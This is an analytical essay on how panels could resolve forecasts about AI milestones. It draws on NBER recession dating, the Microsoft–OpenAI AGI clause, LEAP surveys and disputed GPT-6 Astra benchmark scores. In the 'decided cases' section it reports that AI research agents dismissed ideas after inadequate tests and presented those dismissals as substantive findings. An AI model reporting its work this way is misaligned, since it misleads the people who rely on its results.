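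The researchers' statistical method adds one to each count and two to the total. This gives an annulment rate of 3.9% (4/102, 95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and an error rate of 4.9% (5/102, 95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Bosse and colleagues compare the annulment rate favourably with about 8% at Metaculus, but 8% is within the interval, and some Metaculus questions run for decades. When forecasters separately rated 149 of the system's questions, they also rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

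Questions due within three months are easier, because most sources survive that long and words keep their meaning. Even so, the checker wanted to annul three questions, all because data was missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. If 1% of the remaining questions lost their source every three months, about 55% of all questions would have lost it after 20 years (1 − 0.99⁸⁰).

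The agents also had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether US officials would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents searched the web instead of the official database and got the answer wrong. On their own, they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. A panel that uses such agents for a first search should therefore be wary when they report a clear answer.

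A person with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average, and up to 55, to check a question. Most of these questions would probably have fallen within Metaculus' 15-minute limit. Deciding whether an AI system has done original research would take much longer.

### What the instructions must settle

The instructions should first tell members whether to follow the letter of the question or its intent. Manheim's compromise works well if the organisers state the question's purpose in a sentence or two. The choice can change many verdicts. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* counts nine of 65 predictions about sales as plausibly correct. Three of the nine were statements that a product was "at least" some number of years away. Read literally, they would have been correct even if nobody had ever sold any cultured meat, though the speakers probably meant that it would arrive soon after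 that period.

Panel members also need to know which source takes precedence when sources conflict. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the model doesn't mention this. The omission doesn't disprove the claim, but a panel would need to know whether a company's announcement is enough evidence on its own. A sensible order would put independent tests first, then technical documents with data, then announcements.

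The standard of proof matters when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose members are 70% sure that an event happened. They should resolve the question Yes if the standard is "more likely than not", but No if they must be 90% sure. The lower standard should produce fewer wrong verdicts overall. The higher one may be better if a mistaken Yes would be especially harmful, for example because it triggers a large payment. Forecasters need to know the standard in advance, since a stricter one lowers the probability they should give to Yes.

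AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so the instructions should state whether an unreleased system counts. If it does, the company should have to give the panel its records or let an outsider test the system. The instructions should also cover evidence that appears after the deadline. For example, a company might reveal in 2032 that its system met the criteria in 2029, a year before the deadline. The panel could accept such evidence until a fixed date and treat the event as having happened in 2029.

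Tests can change after people have forecast on them, as FrontierMath did when Epoch AI corrected its faulty problems. The instructions could let a corrected version replace the original if the changes only repair errors. If the new version is also harder or easier, panel members should estimate how an AI system would have scored on the original. They should not count a high score if the developer trained the system on the answers.

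Members may also be unable to decide. Suppose a forecaster expects a 30% chance of a clear Yes, a 50% chance of a clear No and a 20% chance that the panel cannot tell. The forecast with the best expected Brier score depends on what happens in the last case:

| If the panel cannot decide | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Nobody scores the question | 37.5% |
| The question resolves No | 30% |
| The outcome counts as 0.5 | 40% |

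Organisers should therefore choose one treatment before anyone forecasts. A partial verdict, such as 0.5, makes sense when an event has partly happened, for example if a system met two of four equally important conditions. It is less suitable for expressing doubt about the evidence, because members who want to avoid an argument could use it in every difficult case.

The default outcome should depend on why there is no verdict. If members have met and the evidence falls short of the standard, No is a reasonable default. If the panel no longer exists and no successor can be found, annulling the question would be safer, because anyone who had bet on No could otherwise profit from the panel's collapse.

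Finally, the organisers should name one person or a small committee to clarify the text before the deadline. Metaculus administrators are most willing to clarify a question when it has just opened, when it contains a contradiction, or when the added detail would not much change its meaning. They demand stronger evidence from people who first complain after forecasting has closed. The named person or committee should publish every answer with its date, so that nobody gains from a private reply. If a clarification changes the meaning, the organisers should score earlier forecasts under the old text or let people withdraw them.

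### A months-long research project

Suppose the organisers want people to forecast when "an AI system has carried out a months-long research project without human direction". Almost every part of this criterion is ambiguous. "Months-long" could refer to the time the system takes or the time a person would need. "Carried out" could mean finished or done well. "Without human direction" might rule out a person choosing the research question, or only rule out help once the work has begun.

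A weak version could read: "By the deadline, an AI system has produced a written report and working code on an AI research question that would take a skilled researcher at least two months to answer. People may set the question, budget and general rules beforehand, but may not help with the research afterwards."

A strong version could add these conditions: "An outside body must register five such projects before they start. For at least three of them, two out of three independent specialists must judge the report good enough for a leading conference, without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The panel must receive complete records of each project."

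OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern" would not satisfy either version, because the tasks are too short and people direct the work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company now has such an intern. It defines this as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

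Anthropic's figure is harder to assess. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is also a share of all the work, so a panel can't tell from it whether any single project would have taken a person two months. On this evidence, the panel should find that neither version has been met, and it could ask Anthropic for the records of its longest project.

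Kirgis and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

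Under the weak version, a panel could still resolve the question Yes. The agents produced papers and code, and nobody appears to have helped with the research. The remaining doubt is about length, because Kirgis and colleagues mention the original authors' months of effort but also describe such questions as "weeks-long". The panel would have to ask those authors how long they had worked. If the answer was two months or more, two papers that experts had firmly rejected would have met the milestone. The weak version therefore makes it too easy to count a finished project as a successful one.

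The strong version would resolve No, because neither paper was good enough. Hiding who wrote each report also addresses a weakness in the study, whose reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias alone probably doesn't explain scores this low, but it would make a closer result harder to trust.

Acceptance by a conference would be a simpler criterion, but a poor one. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 of them gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Registering projects before they start prevents developers from hiding failures. Acceptance also doesn't show that an AI did all the work. Intology reported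 that ACL 2025, a major language-research conference, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, but people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

The strong version has its own weakness because someone has to organise the five projects. If nobody does, the question will resolve No even if AI systems could easily have succeeded, much as the missile bet did when officials stayed silent. The organisers should therefore pay for the test themselves or let the panel accept equivalent evidence. A No in October 2026 would mean only that nobody had demonstrated the ability. Developers have released stronger models since the study, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

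### Adding decided cases

However carefully the organisers write these conditions, members will meet situations that the wording doesn't clearly cover. The organisers should therefore attach a list of sample cases, each with a ruling and a reason. Forecasters can use the cases to see roughly where the line is, and somebody who joins the panel in 2040 can see how the original drafters understood their own words. For the strong version, the list might include these:

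| Case | Does the project count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A technician restarts a crashed server | Yes | This does not help with the research itself |
| A researcher picks the best of the system's three drafts | No | Choosing between results is a form of direction |
| The system shows convincingly that a method does not work | Yes | A negative answer is still an answer |
| The system rejects an idea after a test too small to be reliable | No | The evidence does not answer the question |
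| A company announces success but withholds its records | No, unless the records arrive in time | The panel cannot check for human help |

The fourth case comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the dismissal as a substantive finding. Borderline cases are the most useful because panel members are unlikely to need help with easy ones.

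Before the question opens, several people who did not write the criteria should rule on each case separately, without seeing the drafters' answers. If they disagree, the drafters can still fairly change the wording. The drafters should also add to the instructions that the list of cases is incomplete and that the reasons matter more than the details, because a panel in 2040 may never see a case that involves a crashed server or three drafts.

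## How the NBER dates recessions, and whether AI milestones can be dated the same way

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit organisation, has a long-standing Business Cycle Dating Committee that decides in hindsight the months in which each American recession began and ended. The US government publishes no dates of its own. The Commerce Department began printing the NBER's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and economists, journalists and officials now treat them as close to official. A panel dating AI milestones would have a similar job, but with much worse data.

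### What the committee decides

The committee looks for peaks, the months when economic activity is highest before a significant decline, and troughs, when activity is lowest before a lasting rise. A recession runs from the month after the peak to the month of the trough. It is a period when activity is falling, and activity can still be low after it ends. After the trough of June 2009, for example, the number of jobs on company payrolls didn't return to its earlier peak until May 2014.

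The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that affects much of the economy and lasts more than a few months. The dating committee considers a decline's depth, diffusion (how widely it spreads) and duration. A decline must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

Members consult six monthly indicators, with money amounts adjusted for inflation:

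- personal income, excluding transfers such as government benefits
- jobs on employers' payrolls
- employment according to a survey of households
- consumer spending
- sales by manufacturers and traders
- industrial production

The indicators have no fixed weights, though the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* says committee members have relied most on income and payroll jobs in recent decades.

The committee dates the quarter of each peak and trough separately from the month, also using gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income, which estimates the same output by adding up incomes. The peak month can fall outside the peak quarter. Suppose activity is 100 in every month of one quarter, then 101, 102 and 90 in the next. The peak month is in the second quarter, but that quarter's average is 97.7, so the peak quarter is the first. Similarly, the peak month before the 2020 recession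 was February 2020, but the peak quarter was the last one of 2019. A forecasting question should specify whether it uses the monthly or quarterly date.

### Why the wait varies from four months to 21

The NBER's announcements since 1980 came between four and 21 months after the turning point:

| Peak | Months to announcement | Trough | Months to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
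| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The NBER's committee has announced peaks about seven months after they occurred, on average, and troughs about 15 months after. It has no deadline. It announces a trough only once members are confident that any new decline would count as a separate recession. To announce a peak, they must be confident that the decline is already serious enough to count as a recession, even if a recovery began at once.

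The March 1991 trough took longest to identify because the indicators disagreed. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 22, 1992* (1992), sales reached their low in January 1991 and industrial production in March. Income kept slipping until November 1991 and payroll jobs until January 1992, although each ended only 0.07% below its April 1991 level. If the economy had shrunk again, the trough might have been much later, so the committee waited until GDP had passed its old peak and the recovery looked strong. It chose March because various averages of the monthly indicators were lowest then.

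The start of that recession had been hard to date too. Robert Hall, then the committee's chair, reports in *The business cycle dating process* that employment peaked in June 1990, income in July, sales in August and industrial production in September. He calls July a reasonable compromise, since income and employment cover the whole economy and industrial production doesn't. The committee had published an interim statement, the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 21, 1990* (1990), in which members said that the peak would probably fall between June and September but that many of the figures were still preliminary.

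Members could date the 2020 peak much faster because output and employment collapsed in March, but they still had to correct for unusual data. The payroll survey counted staff on paid furlough as employed, so it understated the fall in work. Members therefore also looked at the household survey, which left these people out, and at new claims for unemployment insurance, which they normally give little weight.

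The harder question was whether such a short slump could be a recession. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020), members decided that it could because the decline was so deep and widespread, though they did not yet know how long it would last. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put the trough in April 2020, before the June announcement, which made the recession two months long, the shortest on record. Most people would probably agree with the verdict, but a forecaster who had taken the definition's "more than a few months" literally could reasonably have complained.

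The committee's caution makes its dates less useful for immediate decisions. In three of the six recessions, it didn't announce the start until the month the recession ended or later. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) points out that policymakers trying to soften a recession can't wait that long. People waiting for a forecast to resolve can usually accept such a delay.

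The NBER's dating committee has never changed a date it announced since it was set up in 1978. This is partly because it waits for better data, but it doesn't show that every date is right. Romer and Romer (2019), both committee members at the time, argue in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* that the NBER should reconsider its dates and had not seriously done so for more than 40 years. They expect small corrections and doubt that any recession since 1948 would disappear.

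### How the criteria have changed

Romer and Romer's history shows that the NBER's recession dates don't all measure the same thing. NBER researchers chose the dates up to 1927 largely from written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes of activity with the long-term trend removed. Removing an upward trend tends to make peaks earlier and troughs later. For the Great Depression, researchers listed forty series, including pig iron production and freight car loadings.

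After the Second World War, NBER researchers used unemployment and several series not adjusted for inflation, which can rise with prices while output falls. They also revised some earlier dates. In 1975, they moved three peaks by one month each and one trough from August to May 1954. Romer and Romer think the dates before the Depression are so different from the modern ones that the NBER should either redo them or list them separately.

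The criteria became more consistent after 1978 but kept changing. The committee stopped using unemployment to date recessions and came to rely only on inflation-adjusted measures. In a memo, Hall, Feldstein and colleagues (2003) called GDP the single best measure of activity, but the committee now gives GDP and gross domestic income equal weight when it looks at quarterly output.

The choice of measure can greatly affect the verdict. The committee decided that the recession had ended in November 2001. After that month, GDP grew but employers cut almost a million jobs. The committee acknowledged in the memo that a definition based on employment, or on how much of the economy's capacity was in use, would also be defensible. Under either definition, the recession might still have been going on in 2003. Members used output because they had dated earlier recessions that way.

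Romer and Romer propose defining a recession as a rapid rise in slack, meaning idle workers and unused capacity, instead of as a fall in activity. The two definitions identify much the same recessions in the United States since the late 1940s. They differ for Japan after 2012, where long-term growth was so slow that minor dips in GDP produced four possible recessions while unemployment fell steadily. Romer and Romer think at most one of the four would be a serious candidate under their definition. A definition can therefore work well for decades and then start to identify the wrong events because the background trend has changed.

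### How closely mechanical rules match the dates

The committee's dates can be more stable than the results of a fixed rule. Its critics, as the economist Jeffrey Frankel describes them, say that it is slow and that it replaces an objective rule with the opinions of elite professors. They usually have in mind the rule most other countries use, which defines a recession as two successive quarters of falling GDP. Results under that rule can change whenever statisticians revise the data. Until July 2002, official figures showed GDP falling in only one quarter of 2001, so under the rule there was no recession. Revised figures then showed it falling in three successive quarters, which met the rule. By July 2008, further revisions had left only the first and third quarters negative, so the rule was no longer met. The committee kept its date of March 2001 through these revisions.

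The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule in 2019 as a trigger for government spending. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low over the previous 12 months. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the rule had signalled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It had also signalled two of them too early and given one false alarm, in 1976.

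The Sahm rule gave another signal in July 2024, when its indicator reached 0.53. The NBER's main indicators did not point to a recession, and Sahm herself doubted there was one. As of October 2025, the committee had announced no peak later than February 2020. Michaillat and Saez (2024) note in *Has the Recession Started?* that the July reading came from rounded unemployment rates. With unrounded rates it was 0.49, just below the threshold, though it reached 0.54 in August.

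Michaillat and Saez's rule uses the rise in unemployment or the fall in job vacancies, whichever is smaller. A recession is possible when this number reaches 0.3 points and certain at 0.8. On average, the rule detects recessions 0.8 months after they start, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. In August 2024 the number was 0.54, so they put the chance of a recession at (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 48%. That calculation assumes the probability rises linearly between the thresholds, and nine recessions are too few to establish that.

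These rules match the committee's dates partly because their designers chose the thresholds to fit those dates. Many other rules would fit equally well. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) reports 137,457 rules that detect US recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a mistake, so it chooses among them by how early and how consistently they signal. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) uses the same two criteria. A rule's perfect record in one country is also weak evidence that it will work in another. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that the Sahm rule identified only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions.

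Romer and Romer ran a more independent check, using a statistical model that sorts quarters into two types by GDP growth, without using the committee's dates. Growth averaged 3.9% a year in one type and −1.6% in the other, and the economy was in the low-growth type about 14% of the time. The low-growth quarters corresponded closely to the committee's recessions, which is good evidence that the committee is dating something real.

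The model's results differed most from the committee's dates when Romer and Romer applied it to measures of slack. The committee counts the first half of 2008 as part of a recession, but the model put the probability of recession at 21% for the first quarter and 43% for the second. These are hindsight estimates, based on data up to 2019. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* instead reconstructs what such models would have shown using the figures first published at each date. It finds that waiting for one more quarter of GDP data, or one more month of the monthly indicators, reduces the risk of a wrong call.

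A formula can find most recessions, often faster than the committee. Its members are more useful when the data are misleading or the case is new, as with the furloughed workers of 2020. A single recognised panel also stops people from choosing whichever dates suit their argument.

### What would be different for AI

Government agencies publish the committee's main indicators on a regular schedule and have no obvious stake in when a recession starts. A panel on AI would have to rely on tests that soon stop being informative and on figures from companies with a strong interest in the verdict. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, was nearly solved within 14 months of its launch. Anthropic could change how its models rate their own share of its research, or stop publishing the figure. The panel would need to reach agreements for access to the underlying records before the companies know what date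 those records will support.

The NBER committee waits to see whether the economy will turn down again. An AI panel doesn't need to wait for that reason, because a threshold one system has passed stays passed even if another system does worse the next month. The panel does need time to find out whether the first result was genuine, by repeating the test, looking for leaked answers and checking whether people helped. Epoch AI's corrected FrontierMath problems appeared about 11 months after Tier 4 was launched, so a wait of about a year seems sensible for a milestone that depends on a new test. The panel should still collect evidence immediately, since a company may withdraw a model or delete its logs. Meanwhile it could publish a likely range of dates, as the NBER did in December 1990.

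Using the first apparent success would date the milestone too early. Suppose luck or a faulty test creates a 5% chance of a false pass each month, independent of other months. Over two years, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the panel requires passes in two successive months, the chance of a false verdict falls below 6%. But leaked answers would make the errors repeat, so the second pass should come from a fresh set of problems.

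The threshold for a milestone that AI reaches only once, such as the first automated research laboratory, also can't be calibrated on past cases. Sahm, by contrast, could see which rise in unemployment had separated past recessions from false alarms. Panel members could practise on older milestones, such as when computers became better than people at chess. One member might say 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match, while another might choose the date when ordinary computers could reliably beat grandmasters. This exercise would show whether members understand the criteria in the same way, but the organisers would still have to choose the threshold based on what they want to know.

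The choice of threshold or indicator matters less when change is fast. Anthropic estimates that the share of research that its models lead grew by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that pace, raising a threshold from 50% to 60% would delay the date by about two and a half months. At one point a month, the delay would be ten months. Recessions show the same pattern. The main monthly indicators peaked together in February 2020 because the fall that followed was so steep, but in the summer of 1990, when the economy was flat, they peaked in four different months.

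Indicators for AI will probably need replacing more often than pig iron and freight cars did. That creates a conflict between forecasters, who need the criteria they saw to stay fixed, and historians, who want the best current account. The panel could give two dates for each milestone. The first would use the original criteria and become final once the panel has scored the forecasts. Later members could revise the second as evidence and definitions improve.

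### A rule for dating automated AI research

Suppose the milestone is that AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI companies. This is closer to a recession than a single test score is, because it can vary in depth, spread and duration. When the question opens, the organisers could name the five companies with the most computing power for training AI. For each company, independent auditors would measure three things every month:

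| Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of a random sample of research work that AI completed without human help | 50% |
| Research projects in the latest registered set of five that AI completed to a publishable standard | 3 |
| Fall in research output when randomly chosen teams work without AI | 50% |

A company would qualify in the first month when at least two indicators reached their thresholds, provided at least two stayed there for the next five months. The milestone date would be the month when the third company qualified, and the panel would announce it at least a year later. If companies qualified in March, June and November 2030, the date would be November 2030, and the panel would announce it in November 2031 or later.

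The first indicator depends on how the auditors count work. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, each worth a day of a person's time, and AI does 20 of them. AI then becomes cheap enough for the staff to give it 100 extra tasks, each worth a tenth of a day. By number of tasks, its share rises from 20% to 60%, though people are still doing the same 80 days of work. Weighted by the time a person would need, its share rises only to 27% (30 days out of 110). Auditors should therefore use the weighted figure. But the weights will become guesswork once people have stopped doing some of the tasks and nobody knows how long they would take.

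The third indicator is the most direct measure of how much a company depends on AI, and probably the one companies would resist most. Few would want their teams to work without AI while competitors kept using it. Staff who have grown used to AI may also work badly without it for a few weeks, which would exaggerate AI's contribution. If three of the five companies refused the audits, the panel could not date the milestone, however advanced their research had become.

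The rule could also miss the most important case, in which one company automates nearly all its research and pulls far ahead while the other four stay below 50%. The organisers could borrow the committee's approach and let extreme depth make up for limited spread, for example by accepting a single company that stays above 95% on the first indicator for a year. They would have to write this exception into the criteria before anyone made a forecast, because forecasters who expected one company to pull ahead would give an earlier date if they knew about the exception.

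## Who decides whether AGI has arrived

As of October 2026, no panel seems to have ruled on whether AGI exists, so a designer has to learn mainly from how people framed the question. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote an AGI panel into a contract and then apparently dropped it. A research institute asked experts to forecast their own future vote, and company leaders announced an answer without consulting a panel.

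### The panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, so the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is vague for a commercial contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a news report that the companies privately adopted a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies still needed judges, because a system might be able to earn the money years before it had earned any.

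In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. If the panel verified one, OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would end, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

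OpenAI did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what test they would apply or how they would vote. It gave no deadline for a ruling and described no appeal process. The panel's announced job was only to verify a declaration of AGI, so it apparently could not act unless OpenAI made one. In a February 2026 joint statement, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding were unchanged, but they published neither. An outsider who could forecast progress in AI therefore still could not have forecast how the panel would rule.

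Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and Tech Trenches (2026), a commentator's blog, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". They are probably right, though the companies do not appear to have announced that the panel has ended or that it ever had members.

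Both companies had reasons to prefer a fixed end date to a panel's verdict. Under the October terms, the earlier the panel ruled, the less OpenAI would pay Microsoft. Suppose the payments were $5 billion a year, with a 70% chance that a verdict would end them after one year and a 30% chance that they would run for ten. OpenAI would expect to pay $18.5 billion, but would actually pay either $5 billion or $50 billion. With a fixed four-year term, it would pay $20 billion, slightly more than it expected to, but would avoid the worst case. Microsoft would no longer risk receiving only $5 billion, and neither company would have to spend years arguing over the panel members' independence. OpenAI said that the new deal offered "greater predictability".

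Under the October deal, the research rights would expire after 2030 if the panel had not ruled. OpenAI announced no such date for the revenue share. A panel whose verdict affects this much money needs a default for every payment in case it doesn't rule. Otherwise, the parties will have a strong reason to remove the panel from the deal.

### Experts forecasting their own vote

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen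 if it does.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability of majority agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

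Allowing for the 20% chance of no agreement this century, the probability by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The probability reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people's answers.

LEAP's panelists at least know the definition and the voting rule, whereas those in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract were private. But a footnote in the institute's report gives a different definition, a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system slightly better than the 90th percentile at everything would meet only the main definition, while one that beat the best people at 95% of all tasks but was useless in a single occupation would meet only the footnote's. Voters in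 2050 will need to know which definition applies.

An earlier LEAP question caused a different problem, because the institute reported a predicted share of panelists as a probability. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

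*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, two panelists could both have answered 23% while expecting very different futures:

| | Panelist E | Panelist F |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 30% chance that 70% choose "rapid"; 70% chance that 3% do | Certain that 23% choose "rapid" |
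| Average share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that a majority choose "rapid" | 30% | 0% |

The average share equals the probability if everyone is sure to agree afterwards, as they would about whether a volcano had erupted. Even then, a panelist who thought an eruption had a 30% chance might answer 0%, the most likely share, rather than 30%, the average share. The LEAP question didn't specify which to give.

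One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, defended the approach as intersubjective resolution, in which forecasters predict what a group will say because no outside fact can settle the question. The author agreed that the report should explain this more clearly. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because forecasters give the probability that the share will exceed half.

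The critic also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree this much about the present may also disagree about whether a system meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

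Small changes in wording can matter too. The critic cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median date for AGI by 69 years. LEAP's definition uses both words, so its voters will have to consider whether a system that can do nearly all the tasks in a job can do the job.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

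Brockman also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

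Brockman predicted what people will conclude in hindsight, but nobody can score his forecast because he did not say who those people would be or what definition of AGI they would use. A version that could be scored might be that, in September 2028, at least six of nine named judges will date the first system to meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI to between March 2026 and March 2027.

Others soon gave their own verdicts. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

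### Two scores on one test

The most disputed evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that AI systems have to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the Provider Adapter also let it keep its hidden reasoning between requests and use OpenAI's method of compressing long conversations.

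The two scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% at the "max" setting, and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high", so the harness made a large difference at either setting.

A panel would have to decide which harness is fair. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet suggested a rule in August after a dispute over an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude harnesses custom-made for the test but allow general settings available to all of a developer's customers. Under that rule, the higher score seems the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra. The lower score is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions too.

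Neither score establishes AGI. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median among members of the public who completed each level, whereas LEAP's definition requires a comparison with professionals at the 90th percentile.

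The published figures also changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in an advance draft and 99.9% on the later public page. OpenAI may just have switched from the "max" result to the "high" one. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. The evidence file should therefore include dated copies of the company's pages.

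### Where a panel would divide

OpenAI's charter and LEAP ask for quite different things:

| | OpenAI's charter | LEAP | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Most economically valuable work | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Tests cover only some kinds of work |
| Compared with | "Humans" | 90th-percentile professionals in 2025 | Some tests have no human baseline of this kind |
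| Autonomy | "Highly autonomous" | No separate requirement | 72.6% on a test of computer use, 41.4% on one of business workflows |
| Cost | No limit | Five times human labour | Depends on the job |
| Availability | No requirement | On sale | On sale, with some abilities restricted |

Members using the charter's definition could reasonably disagree about how to measure "most", since they might count tasks, hours or wages. The charter also does not exclude physical work. If physical work made up 45% of the total, a system that could only use computers would have to outperform people at 91% of the remaining work to meet the definition. A member who left out physical work would set a much lower threshold.

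Panel members would also disagree about whether Astra is autonomous enough. A member voting Yes could point out that, according to Business Standard, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and succeeded more often. A member voting No could reply that it still failed most of the business workflows. Live Science reports that Astra also ranked lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's independent version of GDPval, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI created GDPval but, according to Tech Trenches, did not publish a GDPval score for Astra at launch. On this evidence, the panel should probably find that Astra has not been shown to meet the charter's definition.

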